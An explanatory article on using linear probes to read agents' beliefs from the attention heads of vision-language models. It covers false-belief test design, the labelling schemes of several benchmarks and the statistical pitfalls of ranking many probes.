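# Linear probes for first-order and second-order beliefs in the attention heads of vision-language models

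## Beliefs, false-belief tests and attention heads

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video frames as input alongside text. Since 2025, a few research groups have asked whether the internal activity of VLMs contains information about what the agents in a scene believe. Researchers give the model a scene in which one agent sees, or misses, an event. They record the numbers computed by one attention head, a small component of the model, and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the agent's belief from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on scenes left out of its training, the head's activity contains information about the belief that a linear classifier can extract.

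The method comes from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, in which Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes for beliefs on the attention heads of a text-only model given short stories. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to VLMs in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* and built GridToM, a set of short videos in which two agents move between rooms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used real first-person video in *Video-Only ToM*. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) tested in *CARD* whether a belief that probes can read affects the action a model chooses.

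### The unexpected-transfer test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists usually test for it in children with the unexpected-transfer test, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) describes the best-known version, which uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

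If Sally instead stays and watches the marble being moved, she knows that it is in the box, so "the box" is the right answer. But a child who has no grasp of beliefs and just names the marble's location would also say "the box". This version is the true-belief (TB) condition, in which the agent sees the change and her belief matches reality. The original story is the false-belief (FB) condition, in which she misses the change and her belief differs from reality. Tracking Sally's belief and reporting the state of the world give different answers only in the FB condition, so psychologists have treated success in that condition as stronger evidence that a child understands beliefs.

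In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing preschool children passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, and all 16 pointed to the marble's real location. As controls, Baron-Cohen and colleagues also asked where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning, and every child answered both questions correctly. Without those controls, a wrong answer about Sally might have meant only that the child had lost track of the marble.

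The FB condition is also insufficient on its own, because a child who always names the marble's first location would pass every FB story without considering Sally. The same child would fail every TB story, so a sound test needs both conditions, built from scenes that match except for what Sally could see. Sally is the protagonist, the character whose belief the question is about. An imaginary observer who sees every event has the omniscient perspective, and some papers call this observer the oracle.

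A first-order belief is an agent's belief about the world, such as Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket. A second-order belief is one agent's belief about another agent's belief, such as Anne's belief that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. The marble ends up in the box in all four versions of the story below.

| While Anne moves the marble | Sally thinks it is in the | Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the | First-order condition | Second-order condition |
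|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally is away, and Anne knows it | basket | basket | FB | TB |
| Sally watches, and Anne sees her watching | box | box | TB | TB |
| Sally watches secretly through the keyhole | box | basket | TB | FB |
| Sally is in the room but looks away, and Anne does not notice | basket | box | FB | FB |

For a second-order question, the condition depends on whether Anne is right about Sally's belief, regardless of where the marble is. The classic story, in the first row, is a second-order TB case even though Sally is mistaken. Children usually pass first-order tests from about age four and second-order tests some years later. Psychologists have not settled whether the delay comes from the idea that a belief can be about another belief or from the stories being more complex.

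### From video frames to the output of one head

Suppose researchers show a VLM the Sally story as a short video. They give the model only a few frames, seven in the GridToM tests. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns each frame into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A small adapter then converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors of the length that the language model uses for words. The text that follows, for example the statement "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", becomes text tokens. The model joins the m visual tokens and the n text tokens into one sequence and passes it through the L layers of a language model.

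Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Each layer has H attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token to another, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

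That division of labour is a good reason to look for beliefs in the heads. Sally's departure, the transfer of the marble and the words of the statement are at different tokens, and only attention can combine them. However, a probe on a head can detect what an MLP computes only if a head in a later layer reads it.

Head h in layer l works in two steps. It first multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_j^{l}$ of each token j by a matrix $W_V^{l,h}$, which gives a shorter "value vector" $v_j^{l,h}$. Then, for token i, it forms a weighted sum of the value vectors of that token and all earlier ones:

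$$z_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{l,h}\, v_j^{l,h}, \qquad v_j^{l,h} = W_V^{l,h}\, x_j^{l}$$

The weights $A_{ij}^{l,h}$ are the head's attention pattern, which determines how much the head takes from each token. They are never negative, they add up to one, and the head recomputes them for every input. The attention-head output $z_i^{l,h}$ is a vector of D numbers. It is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which contain the information the head carries over. Suppose that, at the last word of the statement about Sally, a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a visual token showing the empty doorway and 0.3 on the word "basket". Its output is then 0.7 times the first token's value vector plus 0.3 times the second's.

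A second matrix, the output projection $W_O^{l,h}$, then maps the D numbers back to the full width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the contributions of all its heads:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{l} = x_i^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{l,h}\, z_i^{l,h}$$

The MLP adds its own result to $\tilde{x}_i^{l}$, and the next layer begins. (Both formulas leave out a rescaling step that real models apply before each part.)

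Probes read $z_i^{l,h}$, after the weighted sum and before the output projection. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a text-only study of truthfulness, probes at this point, and the VLM studies do the same. One step later, the contributions of all the heads have merged into a single vector, and a probe can no longer separate them. Software usually stacks the H outputs and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which hides the separate contributions. Elhage and colleagues show that the result still equals the sum above, so a single head can be treated as a unit.

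The studies read the heads' activations at the final token. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token has access to every frame and every word.

Much of the VLM work uses two models of modest size. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads, and Qwen2-VL-7B has 28 layers of 28, or 784. Each head's output has D = 128 numbers in both models, so the residual stream is 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers wide in LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 28 × 128 = 3,584 in Qwen2-VL. A probe on one head is a logistic regression, trained to predict Sally's belief by comparing a weighted sum of that head's 128 numbers with a threshold.

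### Why researchers look inside the model

Asking the model where Sally will look and scoring its answer would be much simpler than probing its attention heads, but the answer, right or wrong, may have little to do with beliefs.

Alongside its belief questions, GridToM includes plain questions about the scene, such as how many agents there are, what colour they are and which room each one entered. These serve the same purpose as the control questions of 1985, but models often fail them. People answered 99.9% correctly, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 75.9%, Qwen2-VL-7B 69.4% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B only 37.4%. If a model places the agent in the wrong room, its answer about the agent's belief is hard to interpret. Problems with the answer format can make results just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek-VL2-small scored 5.9% on the same questions, but 89.9% of its responses were invalid,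 so we can infer very little from the score about what the model had extracted from the video.

High accuracy on FB scenes alone can be misleading. Given video and captions together, GPT-4o answered every first-order FB question in GridToM correctly but scored 6.2% on the matching TB scenes. Li and colleagues suspect that it relies too heavily on patterns learned from false-belief tasks, which would lead it to treat the protagonist as ignorant even when the door is open. Without captions, it scored 69.6% on TB and 30.4% on FB. Yet the share of scene pairs in which it got both members right hardly differed, at 6.2% with captions and 5.6% without. The captions changed which answer the model favoured but had almost no effect on its ability to tell the two conditions apart.

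Models can also use word order as a shortcut. The text-only study *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories in which a character can see only one of two painters, and asked which colour the character believes the painted object is. The small model Qwen2.5-3B reached 87% accuracy, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the visible painter acted first or last, which suggests that it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors, so this is a weakness of small models. Most probing studies use small open models, because probing requires access to internal activations. Liu and colleagues raise a related concern about video, that a model may rely on what usually follows from the wording of a question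 and make little use of the frames.

Better tests can expose some of these shortcuts, but they do not show how a model reaches a correct answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, note that text-only models may have memorised false-belief stories or learned their template, because such stories are common in training data. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a matched story and measured how much the answer changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, a group of heads in the middle layers responded when a character's belief had gone out of date. Largely the same heads responded to a photograph that no longer matched the scene, and to a copied variable in Python code that no longer matched the original. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs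 and at 0.87 with those for code. Scoring answers alone would not have revealed this overlap, which is a reason for caution about calling such heads "belief heads".

Probes may also find information in a model's activations that its answers do not show. In their 2023 truthfulness study, Li and colleagues compared how often the text-only model LLaMA-7B answered truthfully with how often a probe on its activations could tell true answers from false ones, and found a gap of 40%. A VLM that gives the wrong answer about Sally might likewise encode the right answer in its activations.

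van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, sort the evidence by level: what a model does, what information its activations contain, and whether that information has a causal role in its behaviour. Probes belong to the middle level. To say that a model "encodes" a belief means here only that a probe can decode the belief's label from its activations. That is a weaker claim than saying that the model uses the belief when it answers or acts. Majumdar and colleagues found the two coming apart in four VLMs playing a cooperative game: probes decoded the protagonist's belief with 78 to 94% accuracy, but pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found left the accuracy of the models' choice of action almost unchanged.

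## Turning scenes into labelled examples

To train a probe, researchers need examples with known labels. They cannot ask a character in a story or video what it believes, so they build scenes in which the belief follows from what the character saw, and assign the labels by rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal because the probe learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones, even if that isn't a belief.

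### One statement, two labels

The VLM studies adapted a scheme that Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) devised for text-only models. Each example is a short story followed by a statement about the world, with no question or instruction. Each statement has two labels. The protagonist label, $y_p$, is true if the protagonist believes the statement. The omniscient label, $y_o$, is true if the statement is correct.

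Their example is about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the TB version of the story Noor sees the swap, and in the FB version she does not. Two versions and two statements make four examples:

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | $y_p$ | $y_o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (TB) | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
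| Yes (TB) | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| No (FB) | The pitcher contains almond milk | false | true |
| No (FB) | The pitcher contains oat milk | true | false |

In the true-belief version, the two labels always agree, so a probe trained only on true-belief stories could be detecting either Noor's belief or the real contents of the pitcher. In the false-belief version, the labels always disagree. If all four examples are equally common, the labels are independent, because Noor believes half of the true statements and half of the false ones.

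The relation between the labels is easy to write down. Let true be +1 and false −1, and let s be +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she does not. Then

$$y_p = s \cdot y_o$$

This makes $y_p$ hard for a linear probe to predict. Suppose a head's output contained only two separate pieces of information, whether the statement is correct and whether Noor saw the swap. The probe's score would have the form $a\,y_o + b\,s + c$. It would have to be positive in the two cases where $y_o$ and $s$ have the same sign, and negative in the two where their signs differ. But the scores in each pair of cases add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be both positive and negative. Such a probe could therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. A probe that clearly does better on new stories is evidence that the model has already combined the statement with what Noor saw.

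The omniscient label is much easier to predict. The almond-milk statement is true in both versions, so a probe for $y_o$ needs no information about Noor. In this story, it could succeed just by detecting whether the statement names the milk that appeared last.

Zhu and colleagues took the story from BigToM, a text-only benchmark. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM (*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, 2023) from a template with a slot for each step in a causal chain: the setting, what the character wants, what she does first, the event that changes the world, and whether she perceives that event. GPT-4 wrote a sentence for each slot, and the researchers assembled the sentences into stories. Changing only the perception sentence turns a TB story into an FB story. The benchmark has 200 filled templates with 25 conditions each, or 5,000 items. Two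 of the researchers checked 100 templates. One judged that 92% followed the intended structure and the other judged that 96% did, so a small share of the labels may be wrong.

Some versions of the BigToM stories include a sentence stating the character's initial belief, such as that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. Zhu and colleagues sensibly left this sentence out of their example, since a probe might otherwise respond to a match between it and the statement. BigToM also has a control condition in which the event changes nothing relevant. For example, a musician starts to play while Noor makes the drink. If Noor fails to notice the musician, she is still right about the milk. The four barista examples cannot separate missing an event from having a false belief.

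The statement can describe an action instead of the state of the world. For a behaviour-prediction task, Zhu and colleagues paired each story with an action the protagonist might take next. They did the same with stories from ToMi, another text-only benchmark, where a typical last line is an instruction to look for the belt in the bathtub. The label is true if the protagonist would act that way, so it depends only indirectly on what the protagonist believes.

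### Building a GridToM scene

Li and colleagues moved this scheme to video. A GridToM scene shows a grid of 10 by 7 squares from above, with a corridor, three coloured rooms and two triangles that serve as agents. One of the agents takes the place of the marble in the Sally story, since the question is where the other agent thinks it is. In one of their examples, the scene runs as follows:

1. The white agent walks from the corridor into the red room and closes the door. The yellow agent sees this from the corridor.
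2. The yellow agent goes into the green room. In the TB version it leaves the door open, and in the FB version it closes the door.
3. The white agent leaves the red room, goes into the purple room and closes that door too.

The yellow agent is the protagonist, and the question is which room it believes the white agent is in at the end, red or purple. The right answer is purple if the green door is open and red if it is closed. For probing, the researchers turn the two options into statements: "The white agent is now in the purple room" and "The white agent is now in the red room". They mark the statement that matches the yellow agent's belief as "belief true" and the other as "belief false". The red-room statement is therefore false in the TB version and true in the FB version, just like the oat-milk statement in the barista story. (In FB scenes the probing examples also differ in whose view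 the video shows, the protagonist's or the omniscient observer's, so the statement is not the only thing that varies.)

Each video comes with a caption that narrates these steps. The caption states what the yellow agent can see but not what it believes. The TB caption includes the sentence "Therefore, the yellow agent can see everything happening outside the green room", and the corresponding sentence in the FB caption means the opposite. A model given both video and caption still has to work out the belief, but it could do so from the caption alone. Li and colleagues gave their models both when they probed them, so accurate probes on GridToM are weak evidence that the models extracted anything about beliefs from the frames.

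The rule about doors is also partly a convention. An agent behind an open door counts as seeing everything outside, whatever the angle, which can clash with physical intuition. Twelve people took the test. With captions, they answered 99.9% of first-order questions correctly in both conditions. With video alone, they answered 99.8% of FB questions correctly but only 84.6% of TB questions, even though the researchers had explained beforehand that closed doors block an agent's view. When a model without captions gives the "wrong" answer to a TB question, the cause may be a different rule about what is visible through a doorway rather than a failure to track beliefs.

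To produce many such scenes, the researchers drew 27 maps by hand in a spreadsheet and checked by script that the rooms were enclosed and the doors correctly placed. Software then chose the colours, planned the agents' paths and rendered the videos. Each map has two sets of starting positions, two initial orientations and six sequences of rooms. Six is also the number of ways to assign three rooms to three roles: the white agent's first room, the yellow agent's room and the white agent's second room. This gives

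$$27 \times 2 \times 2 \times 6 = 648$$

basic samples. Each has a TB and an FB version, which makes 1,296 items.

Li and colleagues set aside 500 samples for testing and used the other 148 for training (111) and validation (37). Since these add up to 648, a "sample" here is evidently a basic sample with both of its versions. Keeping the versions together is good practice because it prevents a probe from being trained on the TB version of a scene and tested on the nearly identical FB version. But at least one map must appear in both the test set and the other 148 samples, because every map yields 24 basic samples and 148 is not a multiple of 24. Good results on the test set therefore show that a method works for new combinations of movements, but not necessarily for new floor plans.

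A full video has about 40 frames, of which the models receive seven. Four are key frames that mark the main stages of the story, and the other three come from the intervals between them.

Each basic sample has three plain questions about the scene, 1,944 in all, which Li and colleagues call "initial belief" questions. In the example above, the question about which room the white agent entered covers only its first move, into the red room. None of the questions is about where the white agent ends up or whether the green door is open. These two facts matter most for the labels, and a model could miss both and still answer all three questions correctly. In the Sally–Anne study, by contrast, one of the control questions was where the marble really was.

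### Household and first-person video

GridToM scenes look nothing like ordinary life, so researchers have also taken examples from more realistic video, where they have less control over what the protagonist sees.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a household simulator to generate 134 videos of a person searching for everyday objects. The videos average 1,462 frames, and a text describes the rooms and the person's actions. Of the 600 questions, 300 are about beliefs. In a typical one, Elizabeth is about to open the fridge. If she has been trying to get a bottle of wine, does she probably think there is wine in the fridge, or that there is not? The right answer is that she thinks there is. This is a true-belief (TB) question if the fridge does contain wine, and a false-belief (FB) question if it does not. Jin and colleagues stress that neither option is certain, and that the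 right answer is only much more likely given what the person does.

In MMToM-QA, the person's belief has to be inferred from their behaviour, whereas in GridToM it follows from what the agent has seen. Li and colleagues point out that viewers can't even tell from the video alone whether the person has noticed a given object. MMToM-QA also lacks matched pairs of videos, so they went through its belief questions by hand to assemble a set of true-belief (TB) and false-belief (FB) samples for a second round of probing.

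These labels have a weakness that the barista story avoids. In both the TB and the FB questions, the right answer is that the person thinks the object *is* in the container, so a probe could predict the protagonist label from whether the statement says "there is" or "there isn't", without any information about the scene. Here the omniscient label is the harder one to predict, because it depends on what the container holds. In a further 100 belief questions, the person has walked past a container without checking it and has not gone back, so the right answer is that they do not think the object is inside. Including enough of these questions would remove the shortcut.

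*EgoToM* goes further towards real life by using first-person recordings of people cooking, repairing things or doing other everyday activities. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4-Turbo an existing written narration of a whole clip. They asked it to pick a moment when the camera wearer moves on to something new and to state the belief that led to the next actions, such as that a thread is too thick for the eye of a needle. For the wrong answers, they gave the model only the narration up to that moment and asked for other plausible beliefs. After automatic filters and human screening, 334 belief questions remained, each with four options.

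The "correct" belief is the one that a language model, having read what happened, judged to best explain what the person did next; the people in the videos were not asked what they believed. Human participants picked the designated answer about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers acknowledge that a person can have several reasonable beliefs at once, and that the line between true and false answers is "sometimes rigid".

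Liu and colleagues used EgoToM to train the probes in VisionToM, their method for improving VLMs' answers. The model received 24 frames and no caption, so no caption could give the answer away. For each question, they kept the video fixed and used the correct answer as the positive example and the incorrect answers as negative examples. They trained on 30% of the questions, about 100 for the belief task, and kept the rest for evaluation. In a separate set of examples, they compared intact frames with frames altered slightly to mislead the model, but those labels describe the state of the video rather than a belief.

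This design has no TB and FB conditions. The label depends on whether the answer is the designated one, and nobody has recorded whether the belief is true. The wording of the answers may also help a probe. EgoToM removed questions that two large language models could answer without any context, but in Liu and colleagues' results, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, still picks the right belief 36% of the time without seeing the video or a narration. The other models listed score between 18 and 30%, so any help from the wording is probably small.

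### Cooperation in Relay Chain

GridToM has no questions about what an agent should do, so Majumdar and colleagues built a new gridworld, Relay Chain, to test whether a model uses beliefs to choose an action. In Relay Chain, a traveller has to pass through two gates to reach a goal, and two other agents each hold a lever that keeps one gate open. A lever-holder should let go once the traveller has crossed its gate, but letting go too early would shut the traveller in.

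Any of the three agents can be the protagonist, and each can see only five squares away. When the protagonist is a lever-holder, the condition depends on the distance between the lever and the gate. The lever-holder can see the traveller cross if that distance is five squares or less (TB), but not if it is greater (FB). The researchers confirmed with an automatic comparison that everything else in the scene, including the traveller's path, stays the same. The model receives four to eight frames from each scene.

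Each of the 444 scenarios has a TB and an FB layout, which gives 888 cases. The event takes place in 300 scenarios. In the other 144, the "counter" scenarios, it never happens, for example because the traveller stops three squares before the gate. The counter scenarios help to separate what the protagonist can see from what occurs. Half of the scenarios are for training and selecting probes, and the other half for the steering experiments.

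Each case has three labels, which the researchers call belief, knowledge and intent. For a lever-holder they work out as follows:

| Does the traveller cross? | Layout | Belief: did the lever-holder see the crossing? | Knowledge: can it tell whether the traveller crossed? | Intent: should it let go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | TB | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes | FB | no | no | no |
| No | TB | no | yes | no |
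| No | FB | no | no | no |

The belief and intent columns are identical because a lever-holder should let go if and only if it has seen the crossing. A model that answered the belief question correctly and acted on that answer would also get the intent question right. To train a probe, the researchers again pair each scene with two opposite statements, such as that the protagonist did or did not see the traveller crossing, and label the correct one as true.

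### What a "true" label means in each study

All of these studies describe their probes as reading beliefs, but the labels differ in what they record:

| Source of examples | TB and FB scenes | The protagonist's statement is "true" if it |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM (text-only) | matched pairs that differ in one sentence | agrees with what the character last perceived |
| GridToM | matched pairs that differ in one door | names the room where the protagonist last saw the other agent go |
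| MMToM-QA, filtered by hand | both conditions, but no matched pairs | best explains the person's present action |
| EgoToM, as used for VisionToM | none | is the designated correct answer |
| Relay Chain | matched pairs that differ in the protagonist's position | is right about whether the protagonist saw the event |

BigToM and GridToM come closest to labelling the content of a belief. In GridToM, the yellow agent watches the white agent enter the red room before closing its own door, so it has a definite belief that later becomes false. A probe that only detected whether the door was open could not identify which of the two statements the agent believes.

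In Relay Chain, the "belief" label records perceptual access to an event. A lever-holder too far from the gate does not see the crossing, but it also sees nothing that would lead it to a definite false belief. It might assume that the traveller is still on the way, or have no opinion. Philosophers and psychologists would call this ignorance rather than false belief. The probes that Majumdar and colleagues describe as decoding belief therefore detect whether a statement about what the protagonist *saw* is correct.

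VisionToM's labels are the furthest from the Sally–Anne test. A probe trained on them might detect the camera wearer's belief, or might equally detect how well an answer fits the objects and activity on screen. The labels can't distinguish these possibilities because the videos include no scene in which the same person, in the same surroundings, believes something else.

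## Training a probe on every attention head and checking its accuracy

Training the probes on labelled scenes takes little time, but judging their accuracy is harder. A VLM has hundreds of attention heads and the datasets contain only a few hundred scenes, so some heads will score well by luck.

### The procedure

Li, Patel and colleagues introduced the practice of probing each head separately and ranking the heads by accuracy in their text-only *Inference-Time Intervention*. The belief studies follow much the same steps:

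1. Give the model a scene followed by one statement, such as "The white agent is now in the purple room".
2. At the last token, store the output of every head.
3. Do this for every scene and statement, and set some of the scenes aside for validation.
4. For each head, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from that head's output, using only the training scenes.
5. Let each probe predict the labels of the validation scenes, and record the share it gets right.
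6. Rank the heads by this validation accuracy.

The protagonist label and the omniscient label each need their own set of probes. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, that means 1,024 probes per label.

Researchers use the ranking to decide which heads to steer. Zhu and colleagues steered the top 16 heads of the text-only model Mistral-7B, and Majumdar and colleagues steered the top 56 in each of their VLMs. Those 56 are 7% of the 784 heads in Qwen2-VL-7B but 21% of the 272 in Gemma-4-E4B, so the same cutoff is less selective in Gemma-4-E4B.

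The main alternative is to probe the residual stream, with one probe per layer. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 text-only models. This takes much less compute for large models, since Llama-2-70B, for example, has 80 layers but 5,120 heads. A residual-stream probe can also use information added by the MLPs, but it cannot distinguish the contributions of individual heads.

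### Fitting one probe

Let z be a head's output for one example, and let the label y be 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns this score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the probe predicts "true" whenever the score is positive. The weight vector w is the probe direction.

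Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise a loss over the N training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is the cross-entropy. Each example adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. The second part, the L2 penalty, grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength.

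A head with only two numbers in its output is enough to follow the fitting by hand. Suppose the first number is 1 if the statement is correct and −1 if it is not, and the second is 1 if the protagonist saw the change and −1 if she missed it. The four kinds of example form the corners of a square:

| Head output z | Omniscient label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
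| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

Training starts with all weights at zero, so every probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If we ignore the penalty for now, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is the average of (p − y)z, which is (−0.5, 0) for the omniscient label. A step of size 1 against the gradient gives w = (0.5, 0). The probe already classifies all four examples correctly, giving "true" a probability of 0.62 for the two correct statements and 0.38 for the two incorrect ones, and the loss has dropped to 0.474.

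Without a penalty, the fitting would never finish, because larger weights push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and the loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. With λ = 0.1, the first weight settles at about 1.63, which gives correct statements a probability of 0.84.

For the protagonist label, the four examples' contributions to the gradient cancel exactly, so the gradient is (0, 0) from the start. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the probe outputs 0.5 for every example. A linear classifier could get three of the four corners right, but logistic regression on balanced data does not find that solution.

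The widely used software library scikit-learn sets the penalty through a number C, where λ = 1/(CN), so a larger C means a weaker penalty. Majumdar and colleagues used the default, C = 1, and Bortoletto and colleagues used C = 10. Li and colleagues specify the sigmoid and the cross-entropy for their GridToM probes but mention no penalty. If they used none, and a linear classifier could separate the training examples perfectly, the length of the weight vector, and possibly its direction, would depend on when training stopped.

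### What the last token can miss

The label depends on both the scene and the statement, and only the last token can draw on all of both.

Zhu and colleagues checked which words in a story influence their probes' output. In the text-only Mistral-7B, they projected the last-token outputs of the best heads onto the probe directions and calculated how sensitive the result was to each word. The most influential words described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it, which are the facts that determine the belief. This shows that information from much earlier in the text reaches the last token, but it does not prove that the model combines that information correctly.

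A probe that reads only this token can miss heads that do the relevant computation earlier, though, for instance at the words in the caption that describe the yellow agent closing the door. If another head then copies the result to the end of the statement, the probe will find that head instead. The model may also compute the belief only when a question requires it, and not when it processes a bare statement. Poor accuracy at the last token is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent from the model.

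### Why training accuracy says little

Li and colleagues do not report how many activation vectors they used to train each GridToM probe, so the counts here are illustrative, based on the dataset's size. With their 111 training samples and two statements per sample, a probe trained on only the TB or only the FB versions would have 222 points in a 128-dimensional space. A probe trained on both versions would have 444.

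Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the share of all possible labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce without a single error. For N points in D dimensions, it is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{D} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

provided that the points have no special alignment, such as three points on one line in a plane. For the four corners of the square above, the formula gives 7/8, or 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are the protagonist labelling and its reverse.

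The formula also gives the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin land tails at most D times. For 222 points, that means at most 128 tails in 221 tosses, which happens about 99% of the time, since the expected number is 110.5. If someone replaced the labels with coin flips, a linear classifier could almost certainly still separate the 222 training points perfectly, so a training accuracy of 100% would not be evidence that the head represents beliefs.

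The share falls quickly as points are added. It is exactly half at 258 points and below one in 10<sup>17</sup> at 444, so a perfect score on 444 training points could hardly be a coincidence. But by a rough calculation, a linear classifier fitted to 444 random labels would still get about three-quarters of them right, so a training accuracy of 75% on that many points would be no better than chance.

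Residual-stream probes are much more prone to this problem. BigToM's 200 templates give at most 800 examples of the four kinds, while Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. When there are more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of the examples.

### The luckiest of a thousand heads

Validation scenes solve this problem for a single probe, because a probe that has only memorised its training points will get about half of the validation labels right. But researchers look at the best of many probes, and the best score is biased upwards.

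GridToM's 37 validation samples give 74 data points if each contributes two statements. Suppose none of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Video contains information about beliefs, and their probes guess independently. The probes would average 37 correct out of 74, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The best of the 1,024 would typically land about 3.25 standard deviations above the average, with 51 correct, or 69%. A reader who saw only the top-ranked heads might mistake this for a modest but real signal.

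The two statements about a scene can make matters worse, because they have opposite labels. If a probe always gives them opposite predictions, it gets either both right or both wrong, and the 74 points are worth only 37 independent guesses. More validation data brings the lucky maximum down:

| Independent validation points | Typical accuracy of the best of 1,024 uninformative heads |
|---|---|
| 37 | 76% |
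| 74 | 69% |
| 148 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 55% |

Many heads carry similar information, so their accuracies are not independent, and the highest accuracy expected by chance is somewhat lower than calculated. The calculation still gives a useful threshold. With validation sets of this size, a best-head accuracy of 70% is almost no evidence of a real signal, but 95% cannot be due to chance.

The simplest remedy is to choose heads on one set of scenes and score them on another. GridToM's 500 test samples have two statements each, which gives 1,000 data points. On these, an uninformative head that came first on the validation set would score between 47% and 53% in 19 cases out of 20. Li and colleagues describe their map of head accuracies as test-set results in the caption but as validation results in the text. Luck can have added only a few percentage points to the best heads' accuracies if the caption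 is right, but it could have added much more if the text is right.

### Repeating the split

To account for luck, Zhu and colleagues trained and scored their text-only probes on 100 different random splits of the data. In their main analysis, a group of heads in Mistral-7B exceeded 80% accuracy on the protagonist label. Averaged over the 100 splits, the best head reached 78.3%. This small drop is what we would expect if some heads had ranked at the top in the main analysis partly by luck. For the omniscient label, the best head averaged 97.8%.

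They then tested whether the probes on the ten best heads had accuracy significantly above 75%. Testing many heads makes false positives more likely, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. All ten results remained significant, with corrected p-values of at most 0.011.

The choice of 75% is a demanding one, since it is the ceiling for a linear probe on a head that contains the two facts only separately. But the margin for the protagonist label is only about three percentage points, and the statistics are less strict than they look:

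- The ten heads were the best of 1,024, and the correction covers only the ten. Multiplying the p-values by 1,024 instead would leave six of the ten below 0.05.
- All 100 splits reuse the same stories. The 95% confidence interval for the best head, 77.4 to 79.2%, describes how much the average varies with the choice of splits. It would shrink further with 1,000 splits, although nobody would have written a single new story.

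Repeating the ranking on a different dataset is a better check. Zhu and colleagues compared each head's accuracy on BigToM with its accuracy on ToMi, whose stories follow a very different template, and found a correlation of 0.86, which luck in a validation set cannot produce. However, part of the correlation may reflect differences between layers, so it does not show that the same individual heads stand out within a layer.

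Majumdar and colleagues repeated their split with three random seeds. The accuracy of their belief probes varied little, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points across the four VLMs.

Their paper also shows why it matters which heads an accuracy describes. For belief probes on Qwen2-VL, the headline accuracy is 81.5%, the average over all heads is 69.3%, the best head reaches 100%, and the heads sampled for a control experiment average 98.1%. All four are "probe accuracy", so a comparison between papers can easily mislead if one reports its best head and the other an average.

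### Control tasks with random labels

A control task uses made-up labels that the model is not expected to encode. Hewitt and Liang proposed such tasks in 2019 for text-only models, giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A flexible probe could memorise these labels in training and apply them to the same words in new sentences. If a probe does almost as well on the made-up labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones may reflect its own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity".

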